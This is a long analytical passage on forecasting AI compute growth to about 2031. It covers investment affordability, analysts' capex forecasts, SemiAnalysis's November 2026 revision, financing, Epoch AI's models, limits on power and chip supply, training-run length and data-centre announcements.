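Spending may also fall after it peaks. Slok notes that US housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP at the start of 2006 to 3.0% in late 2008. Data centre investment is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of US GDP a year, compared with 0.5 for housing investment in its fastest phase, and Slok expects that it could fall at a similar pace. Holding the share constant after the switch date is therefore fairly optimistic if the boom ends because demand disappoints.

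### When leading developers run out of room

A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for as long as there is other companies' compute to take over. In the example that Josh You gave for Epoch AI in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of that compute and grow a third faster than the total. The calculation is the same as for affordability, with the world's compute in place of world output:

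share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share rises to 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. It would reach 100% after ln 5/ln(4/3) = 5.6 years.

The practical limit is lower, because other companies need some of the compute. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's total, and they use much of it for their own models and for choosing which ads and posts to show. If OpenAI and Anthropic could obtain at most 60%, they would reach the limit in 3.8 years. However, some competitors are willing to give up capacity. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

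The growth gap is the weak point of the example. You cautions that the data are too sparse for stable trend lines, and OpenAI's own plans suggest somewhat slower growth. If the company's internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data centre power in 2027 means 12 gigawatts, it implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Better chips would add to that growth, but the gap over the rest of the industry would still narrow, so the headroom would last longer.

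Once the headroom is gone, the affordability limit also gets closer. The leading developers could then keep growing fourfold a year only if worldwide capex grew about 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, spending would go from 1% to 5% of world output in 1.7 years, and it would already be well above 1% when the headroom ran out. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But You doesn't expect AI progress to stall in 2029, since flat capex still adds to the stock of compute and companies can keep training new models with the compute they have.

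A forecast for a single developer therefore needs one switch date for the developer's share of compute and another for total spending. Both dates fall around 2030 in these examples, but for unrelated reasons.

### What banks expect up to 2028

Morgan Stanley expects growth to slow well before spending reaches any of these ceilings. In a forecast reported by The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, in September 2026, the bank expects capital spending by hyperscalers and neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips) to grow 93% in 2026, 61% in 2027 and only 14% in 2028, as spending shifts from chips and data centres towards software. It also points to a power shortfall of 57 gigawatts between 2026 and 2028, and to local opposition that has delayed or cancelled $286 billion of US data centre projects since 2025. The bank still expects demand for compute to exceed supply for many years.

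Goldman Sachs's September forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta follows almost the same pattern. According to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*, a Greek news report, the bank expects capex to grow by nearly 100% in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, when it reaches $1.4 trillion. Construction delays and shortages of power, skilled workers and memory chips could limit this growth.

Projections that go further are even flatter. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the average of analysts' estimates at $777 billion in 2026 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The total is about $5.4 trillion, close to the $5.3 trillion that S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) takes from a different collection of estimates. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline starts from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales and slows more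 gradually. They assume compute grows 5% a year after 2031, and they present the baseline as a scenario for testing assumptions rather than a forecast.

| Yearly growth in capex | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, hyperscalers and neoclouds | 93% | 61% | 14% | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs, five hyperscalers | nearly 100% | 54% | 12% | – | – |
| Analyst consensus, hyperscalers | 87% | about 40% | about 10% | roughly flat | roughly flat |
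| Goldman Sachs Global Institute baseline, all AI | – | 32% | 21% | 14% | 13% |

If these forecasts are right, AI investment levels off at around 1.4% of world output, far below a 5% ceiling. But the forecasts have a poor record. Goldman Sachs found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected capex to grow about 20% in the coming year, but it grew more than 50% both times. Analysts also expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026, but Fitzgerald's figures for four of the hyperscalers show 84% growth in the third quarter. Company plans have been just as unreliable. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that AI companies raised their capex plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026.

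Analysts have therefore kept pushing back the slowdown they forecast. In June 2026, they expected 22% growth in 2027, and by September their estimates implied about 40%. The 12–14% forecasts for 2028 are thus weak evidence that 2028 is the switch date, but better evidence that people who follow these companies closely don't expect 70% growth to last until spending reaches 5% of world output.

### The November 2026 cut: lower prices and lower volumes

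One prominent forecast has recently moved in the other direction. On 13 November 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its projections for spending on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, 11 days after its previous update. The firm sells its *Accelerator & HBM Model* spreadsheet to institutions, so the new figures are public only through summaries. The most detailed is 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026). EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) adds the dollar figures for 2028 and 2030.

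| Year | Accelerator spending, new forecast | Change from previous forecast | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | almost none | – |
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% | 21% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% | 16% |

The percentages in the third column compare two forecasts for the same year. Spending still rises every year in the new forecast, although udn's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈*, a Taiwanese news story, presents the percentages as year-on-year declines.

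SemiAnalysis gives three causes. The leading AI developers added revenue more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, and lenders and shareholders became more cautious about AI infrastructure, especially projects not backed by a hyperscaler. SemiAnalysis considers these two more important than the third, the US midterm elections, which delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

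Lower prices explain about two-thirds of SemiAnalysis's cut to its 2030 spending forecast, in logarithmic terms, and lower volumes about one-third. It reduced spending by 40% but total chip area by only 15%, so spending per unit of chip area falls by 29% (0.60/0.85 = 0.71). Demand for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to the chips, falls by just 12% in 2030. In 2028 it falls by 30%, slightly more than spending, so the near-term cut includes a large drop in volume.

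The calculation treats spending per unit of chip area as a price. This is only an approximation, because a shift to cheaper kinds of chip also lowers that spending. But other details point to falling prices too. According to udn's *SemiAnalysis下修全球AI伺服器資本支出 台、美供應鏈同步受衝擊*, SemiAnalysis expects competition to force Nvidia to accept lower margins. SemiAnalysis also cut its revenue forecast for Broadcom's custom chips by 11%, with no change in volume, because cheaper memory lowers their selling price.

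In SemiAnalysis's new projections, spending grows 21% in 2028 and 5% in 2029, while the chip area shipped grows 80% and 57%. A forecaster who looked only at spending might wrongly conclude that compute stops growing in 2029. SemiAnalysis also cut its projection of power demand in 2030 by 34%, more than it cut chip area, but 60% of that reduction comes from chips it now expects to use less electricity.

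Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus* quotes Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum and disputes the size of the revision. Newman noted that days earlier SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 gigawatts of data centre capacity behind SpaceX's expansion plans, and asked how demand could have collapsed so quickly. He also questioned a 38% cut in the expected price of a future Nvidia chip, from $191,000 to $118,000. Futurum considers plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled, but projects from 2029 onward still open to negotiation. The two firms roughly agree on which years are least certain, since SemiAnalysis also made its largest cuts for 2029 and 2030. Revisions of this size within two weeks suggest that any spending forecast for those years is highly uncertain.

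### Cash flow and borrowing

Companies can run out of money to invest long before the world economy does. The hyperscalers have paid for most of the build-out so far from their own cash flow, but Goldman Sachs now estimates that their capex exceeds their operating cash flow. The affordability calculation can also use operating cash flow as the denominator, and by that estimate the ratio has already reached 100%.

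A rough calculation shows how much outside money the five largest hyperscalers would need at different rates of capex growth. Suppose their capex and operating cash flow are each $800 billion in 2026, and cash flow keeps growing 23% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured. Cash flow is then $984 billion in 2027 and $1.21 trillion in 2028. On Goldman Sachs's path, capex exceeds cash flow by about $200 billion in each of those years. If capex instead keeps growing 70% a year, the gap is about $380 billion in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028. These estimates assume that the companies spend nothing on dividends, share buybacks or acquisitions.

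Outside estimates also suggest that hyperscalers will invest more than their businesses generate in cash. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, cites an equity analyst who expects the four largest to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than they generate. The gap could be larger, since Goldman Sachs's forecast for five companies totals about $3.4 trillion for 2026–2028. Advisor Perspectives expects cash to fall short after 2027 and the hyperscalers to turn increasingly to lenders and shareholders.

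Investment can keep growing even when companies need outside money to fund it. In the June estimate, Hammond added the hyperscalers' cash flow to the amount the investment-grade bond market could absorb. This gave an upper limit of $1.4 trillion for capex in 2027, just above the $1.36 trillion that 70% growth would produce. S&P Global considers investment historically extreme relative to depreciation, but says the build-out hasn't developed the fragile financing of the dot-com boom. Financing another year of 70% growth therefore looks possible. Repeating that growth in 2028 would take around a trillion dollars of borrowing or share sales in a single year.

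Whether investors will provide that much depends on revenue from AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn good returns, nearly ten times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and expects to incur about half by the end of 2030. If revenue grows more slowly than planned, such commitments become hard to meet, and the cloud companies building capacity because of them would have to cut back.

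Tighter financing could also make the boom last longer. In udn's *AI基建融資疑慮升溫 分析師：擴張受限或有助延長景氣強勁時間*, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon argues that limits on financing and supply reduce the risk of overbuilding and a later crash. A forecaster who agrees would use an earlier switch date and then a longer period of moderate growth, as in a damped trend.

### What if AI pays for its own growth?

The main argument against any fixed ceiling is that AI may raise economic growth, which would increase output and give investors a reason to put a larger share of it into AI. Epoch AI's GATE model takes this approach and has no spending cap. In the model, a single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in computing hardware, chip research, better algorithms and ordinary capital. Investment increases effective compute, which lets AI perform a larger fraction of the tasks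 that people do for pay. This raises output, which allows more consumption and more investment. The planner chooses the path that maximizes the total value of consumption over time, giving less weight to later years.

With its default settings, the model puts optimal AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute this mainly to the value of automating labor. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that value. Investing enough to bring full automation forward by even one year could therefore be worth tens of trillions of dollars, so the model's planner invests heavily years before AI produces much.

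The hyperscalers' actual capex in 2025 was $416 billion, about a sixtieth of the model's figure. *GATE*'s launch article calls the immediate jump in investment unrealistic, and Epoch AI says that the model's results depend on its assumptions and that its numbers are unreliable. The gap still needs an explanation, because some explanations imply that investment will catch up and others imply that it won't.

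Uncertainty accounts for part of the gap between investment in *GATE* and actual spending. An optional setting in the model gives the planner several theories of how far additional compute can automate work. The theories predict the same automation at first, but in some of them it stops before covering all tasks, and the planner learns which theory is true only as compute grows. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. They also used a setting in which the planner sees only a tenth of the benefit of research spending, since competitors copy much of what a company discovers. Together, the two settings cut initial investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, still nearly 40 times what the hyperscalers spent. The research setting alone made almost no difference. Investors with stronger doubts would invest less and wait for evidence, so their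 spending could rise quickly after a convincing advance.

Adjustment costs are another candidate. For ordinary capital, GATE uses the formula

total cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

where I is the capital added in a year, K is the existing stock and a sets how strongly speed raises costs. The model treats computing hardware in a similar way. With a = 1 year, increasing the stock by 10% costs 5% extra, doubling it costs 50% extra, and quadrupling it costs 150% extra. These costs are already in the model when it recommends $25 trillion, so they can explain the gap only if expanding quickly is much harder than the model assumes. That is plausible. In the formula, a buyer can always get more capacity by paying more, whereas a company waiting for a power connection or a new chip factory may get nothing for years. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, calls its assumptions about adjustment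 costs controversial.

GATE leaves out the time that businesses need to adopt AI, and it assumes that software can replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment. If slow adoption and the need for equipment delay the payoff by five years, an investor who requires a 10% annual return values it 38% less. Hyperscalers also have to persuade lenders and shareholders to fund the investment in the meantime, whereas GATE's planner can redirect a quarter of the world's output at will.

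A market could also invest more than the planner would. Golub points out that if the winner takes nearly everything, companies may overinvest to secure later monopoly profits. On a call hosted by The Capitol Forum, the economist Jessica Wachter described working backward from observed AI investment to estimate the productivity gains that companies must expect. By that logic, spending 1% of world output implies that investors expect substantial gains, though far smaller or less certain ones than GATE assumes.

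In the affordability calculation, faster economic growth raises the ceiling on AI spending and delays reaching it. Without an AI boost to growth, AI spending absorbs all of the world's real growth after 3.1 years, when it reaches 4.4% of output. If real growth rose immediately to 10% a year, the ceiling would be 15% of output, and spending would take 6.5 years to reach it. At 20% real growth, the ceiling would be 30% of output, and spending would take more than ten years to reach it. Under GATE's assumptions, spending would therefore stay below the ceiling in most ten-year forecasts.

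AI spending can stay on its current path only if world growth accelerates by about 2029, which few forecasters expect. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, who are far more optimistic than most economists, discussed growth of 10% a year by 2035 in a 2025 podcast. If they are right, growth in AI investment would still have to slow around 2030 unless investors funded it years ahead of the returns. It could then speed up again in the mid-2030s, because even if AI investment stayed a constant share of output, it would grow 10% a year in real terms.

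## Chip supply, construction times and announced plans

A company with enough money for more computing power still needs chips, electricity and data centers, and suppliers take years to expand. To estimate when supply limits would slow growth, analysts compare how much of each input the trend requires each year with how much suppliers could deliver. The first year in which any input falls short is the candidate date for switching the forecast from the trend to slower growth.

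Supply limits change over time because shortages raise prices and high prices bring in new suppliers. If electricity is short in 2026, someone may have built a power station by 2030. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of each input current plans will deliver and how long it would take to supply more.

### Power, and the 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030. It estimated the largest single training run that the supply of each input would allow.

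| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one US site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays between steps) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

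The study concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The study projected that power would run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the run required 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. The study projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would save another factor of two, and that runs would last three times as long. The power requirement therefore rises by a factor of 5,000/24, or about 200, to 6 gigawatts.

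The study estimated supply by starting from 40 gigawatts of US data centre capacity and assuming 15% growth a year, which gives 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. One company might devote 26% of that, or about 8 gigawatts, to a single training run, which is slightly more than the run would need.

AI's power supply has grown much faster than this. Stanford's AI Index estimates that AI data centres worldwide were using 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. If three-quarters of that was in the US, the country had already reached 22 of the 30 gigawatts that the study projected for 2030. The study based its estimate of feasible growth on forecasts of actual growth, an approach it described as arguably conservative.

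Individual sites are also growing faster than projected. The largest had about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would in 2028 pass 5 gigawatts, the top of the study's range for 2030.

Developers willing to pay for new gas or solar plants can get more power within three to five years of deciding to build. The study projected that power infrastructure would cost only about 40% as much as the chips it supplies. Power shortages therefore justify expecting delays over the next few years, but not a permanent ceiling.

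Moving data between chips could become a problem before training runs reach the latency limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with current technology, a three-month run can't use its chips efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest runs would reach that size in late 2027. Larger runs would still be possible, but their chips would spend more time waiting for data unless networks or training methods improved.

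### Packaging, memory, fabs and lithography machines

An AI chip combines a processor, made in a fabrication plant (fab), with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins the two. Packaging and memory already limited chip production at the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that they were still the bottlenecks in 2025. Enverus, an energy analytics firm, considers packaging the main near-term constraint.

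These parts of the supply chain can expand fairly quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but the supply chain couldn't have delivered that increase if it had been at a hard limit.

Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing chip fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits. If a company decides at the end of 2026 to build one, the new fab will therefore add little to chip supply before 2031.

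The most distant of these limits is the number of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The compute forecast for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, assumes that about 700 machines will exist by 2031. In theory, they could produce chips for 780–870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onward.

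The EUV machines used to make AI chips also make chips for phones, ordinary computers and other products. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. A 30% share would support roughly 230–260 gigawatts of new AI capacity. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* reports that ASML plans to increase its capacity to produce EUV machines by about 30% in 2027. Because the machines stay in use for many years, this would increase the number in operation by much less than 30%.

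Given these lead times, packaging and memory are likely to limit chip supply over the next year or two, and fabs and EUV machines towards the end of the decade.

### Why Epoch AI's estimates stop at 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, reached almost the same conclusion as the 2024 study. It projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year and that the largest runs will reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It considers the same possible bottlenecks and finds that none clearly prevents this growth, so it treats investors' willingness to pay as the main uncertainty.

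The report differs from the 2024 study in some details. According to the report, developers could use up public human-written text before 2027, and its forecast relies on synthetic data generated by AI models to fill the gap. It also describes much longer training runs as unlikely. Without the threefold increase in length that the 2024 study assumed, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6.

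Both studies stop at 2030 because there is little direct evidence beyond that date. The 2024 study relies on published expansion plans and utilities' forecasts. The 2025 report finds that spending plans support continued growth until 2028, then extends the trend for two more years on the grounds that there is no compelling reason for it to break. Neither study estimates what happens after 2030, so forecasters shouldn't automatically use that year as a switch date.

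The 2025 report does contain one figure that points to a slowdown soon after 2030. It estimates that a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is running. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, installed capacity grows 2.3-fold and runs stay the same length, that share grows by a factor of 1.96 a year:

- It reaches 26%, the share of AI capacity that the 2024 study thought one company could devote to a run, after 3.5 years, in early 2029.
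- It reaches 100% after 5.5 years, in early 2031.

The world's capacity would have to grow faster than 2.3-fold a year to delay these dates.

### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that growth would slow well before it reached a physical limit. Investors are unsure what returns to expect, so they prefer to expand in stages and check the results of each before funding the next. Larger projects also have longer lead times (the time from planning to deploying the resulting model), so investors wait longer for these results as projects grow.

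| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

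Edelman and Ho conclude that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Their table supports this, since a straight line through the midpoints, leaving out rented chips, gives 1.15 years per tenfold increase.

Edelman and Ho apply the rule to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025. At 2.2-fold growth a year, its compute would be worth $1 trillion after 5.3 years, in late 2030. They estimate that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

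Taken literally, the rule gives a delay of 1.8 years, not five. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold increases, and the rule adds one year for each. OpenAI would then reach $1 trillion in 2032.

The 2035 date makes sense if investors wait for results after every 2.2-fold step. Each of these steps adds log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34 years to the lead time, and the extra waiting accumulates from step to step. Over 5.3 steps, the total delay is approximately:

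½ × 0.34 × 5.3² = 4.8 years

This matches Edelman and Ho's remark that the delays accumulate, although they give no formula for the rule. The result depends on how often investors stop to check. If investors committed to a tenfold expansion each time, as in one of the article's examples, they would stop only once or twice on the way to $1 trillion, and the delay would be shorter.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Near the end of the article, Edelman and Ho refer to eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and consider four months plausible. If the delays accumulate, eight months would give a date of about 2034 and four months about 2032.

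Edelman and Ho also discuss ways to shorten the delay. Better benchmarks could show investors the likely returns before deployment, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but mainly in a developer's total compute. They think training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

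### What has happened since

Growth in OpenAI's compute appears to have sped up, although under either reading of the rule it should have slowed from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.8-fold by now. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. After adjusting for the 30% rise in rental prices, its compute would grow 2.3-fold. Anthropic's spending has grown faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

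Growth in the world's total computing capacity has slowed, but the timing doesn't fit the lead-time argument. Epoch AI had estimated growth of about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, whereas capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Most of the drop came from the end of the 2023 surge in H100 sales, before projects became large enough for the longest lead times to matter. Growth in the computing power of new chips has been roughly steady since 2024.

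Estimated compute growth also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve at once, which depends on memory and networking as well as arithmetic. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Much of the increase came from one change of chip generation. In the index, Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as the older H200, while the next generation should improve on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold. The index measures theoretical capacity, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

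Lead times for data centres have been at the short end of Edelman and Ho's estimates. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The largest one cost about $35 billion, and Edelman and Ho's table would suggest two to three years for a project of nearly that size. Developers have also placed orders years ahead without waiting for returns, as Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion show.

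The rule has therefore failed its first test, mainly because investors have been less patient than it assumes. But the industry hasn't yet tested the longest lead time, the four to five years needed for a new fab. If demand for chips outgrows existing fabs, the rule could still become useful around 2030.

### Training runs can't keep getting longer

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. As runs get longer, the disadvantage of starting with older chips and methods eventually outweighs the benefit of extra training time.

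The best length follows from a simple calculation. Suppose that a model must be ready by a fixed date and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r. A run of t years then delivers effective compute proportional to:

t × e^(−rt)

The first factor is the time available, and the second is the penalty for starting with older technology. Their product is largest when t = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The longest worthwhile run is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

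Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The March 2029 date given earlier comes from a draft of the analysis, which assumed that runs could last a full year. The published estimate is better for forecasting because it derives the limit from rates of technical progress.

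Compute growth from longer training runs may end before 2027. *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading training runs have settled at around two months, in which case this growth has already ended. Faster algorithmic progress would also shorten the longest worthwhile run, to 5.7 months if algorithms improved sixfold a year.

Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, including in the middle of a run. But the computing power they use for the largest runs has been growing 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips, so adding chips faster would mean using a larger share of that stock.

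### Projections in gigawatts to 2031

Some newer forecasts measure AI compute by the electrical capacity of the data centres that house it. Europe 2031 projects that this capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. It shows yearly growth slowing from 3.4-fold in the past to 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography.

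According to an earlier draft of the forecast, the later figures are based on a new estimate that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had prepared. This estimate was 300 gigawatts by 2030, down from 435 in the group's April 2025 forecast. *Europe 2031* extended it by a year with a logistic curve, which gave 373 gigawatts. The growth rate for 2031 is therefore 373/300, or about 1.24. Logistic curves always flatten, so this figure is weaker evidence of a slowdown than a separate estimate of chip supply for 2031 would be.

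Europe 2031 checks its total against the capacity of EUV lithography machines. Adding about 340 gigawatts would take 39–44% of what the machines could produce from 2026 onward. That is below the 50% the forecast treats as a conservative limit, but well above the 30% Enverus expects. With a 30% share, the total for 2031 would be around 100 gigawatts lower.

Growth in gigawatts also understates growth in computing power because chips keep getting more efficient. The 2024 Epoch AI study found that computation per watt had improved 1.28-fold a year since 2010. If that continued, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts would mean 1.6-fold growth in computing power. The 3.4-fold and 2.2-fold rates are close to published estimates for computing power, so they may measure computing power while the 1.25-fold rate measures gigawatts. If so, the slowdown is smaller than it looks.

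The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing 1.25-fold a year from the start. It projects that all data centres together will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. If AI data centres had 300 gigawatts of capacity and used only half of it, they alone would need an average of 150 gigawatts.

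The IEA's projection that AI's power use will only triple by 2030 looks too low unless the boom ends soon. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which implies that its power use roughly doubled. For the projection to hold, growth in power use would then have to slow to little more than 10% a year. Still, the IEA left its central projection almost unchanged despite a surge in planned projects, because it expects bottlenecks to hold them back.

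Enverus's projection seems lower than Europe 2031's, but the two may be consistent. Enverus expects yearly production of AI chips to reach 25 gigawatts by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35, while Europe 2031 projects 73 gigawatts of new capacity in 2031. Enverus may be counting only the power that the chips themselves use, without cooling, networking and other equipment. The AI Index figures imply that a data centre needs about 2.5 gigawatts for every gigawatt of chips, so in that case 25 gigawatts of chips would need about 63 gigawatts of capacity.

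The AI Futures Project has published two major pieces of work since Europe 2031 described its 300-gigawatt estimate, but neither directly updates the compute forecast. *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, so it doesn't describe what the group expects by default. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revises the project's predictions of when AI will automate coding, using data on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The 300-gigawatt estimate should therefore count as Europe 2031's account of unpublished work.

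### How far ahead building sites and announcements help

Construction sites provide good evidence about two years ahead. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to date each stage of the largest AI data centres. The latest date in its June 2026 list is April 2028, 22 months later. The largest site it expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, and on that trend it would be about 5.2 million H100-equivalents by then.

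The gap is weak evidence of slower growth. It amounts to a delay of three to four months, and another company could still take the record with a site that Epoch AI doesn't track. By September, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, published by SemiAnalysis, that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. Developers spend much of that time securing permits, power and financing. A data centre that opens in 2030 may therefore already have its land in 2026 but show no construction until 2028, so a lack of construction now on data centres due in 2030 does not mean that growth will stop.

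Announced plans extend further into the future but greatly overstate what companies will build. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, mostly for data centres, compared with the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of the requests as phantom demand from data centres that are unlikely to exist, which leaves about a quarter of the requested capacity.

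Developers have good reason to announce projects early, since publicity can attract customers and investors. Energy Abundance, for example, announced a 5-gigawatt campus that would open its first 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. Until recently, a place in the queue for a grid connection also cost little. Speculative requests began to slow after Texas required a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that developers control their sites.

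Data centre projects also run late. DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, but took 10 or 11. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be ready in the first half of 2027, but after problems with permits and a gas pipeline, Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it in 2029.

Taking announcements at face value can also exaggerate a slowdown. In spring 2026, news outlets reported that half of the US data centre capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. The figure came from a list of projects totalling about 12 gigawatts, of which only 5 were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues respond that many of the missing projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026, and that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of the capacity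 hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. The firm sells this forecast, so it has an interest in defending it.

The projects most likely to open on time have control of their site, a signed grid connection agreement, equipment on order or construction under way. A forecaster can count these almost in full for the next two years and should heavily discount the rest. Europe 2031 instead assumes in its regional estimates that most announced projects will go ahead. It projects almost 21 gigawatts for Europe in 2031, up from 17 in the draft, although Europe will have only about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

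## Projecting adoption and revenue

Money and chip supply determine how much computing power companies can build. Customers' willingness to pay for it depends on adoption, a word that forecasters use for four different quantities:

- the share of people or firms that use AI
- use per user, in hours, tokens or dollars
- the share of work tasks that people do with AI
- revenue from AI products

The share of people who use AI and the share of tasks they use it for can't exceed 100%, so growth in both must eventually stop. Revenue and use per user have no such ceiling, because even though a person's time is limited, an AI system can keep processing tokens and adding to the bill while the person does something else.

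### How much people and firms use AI now

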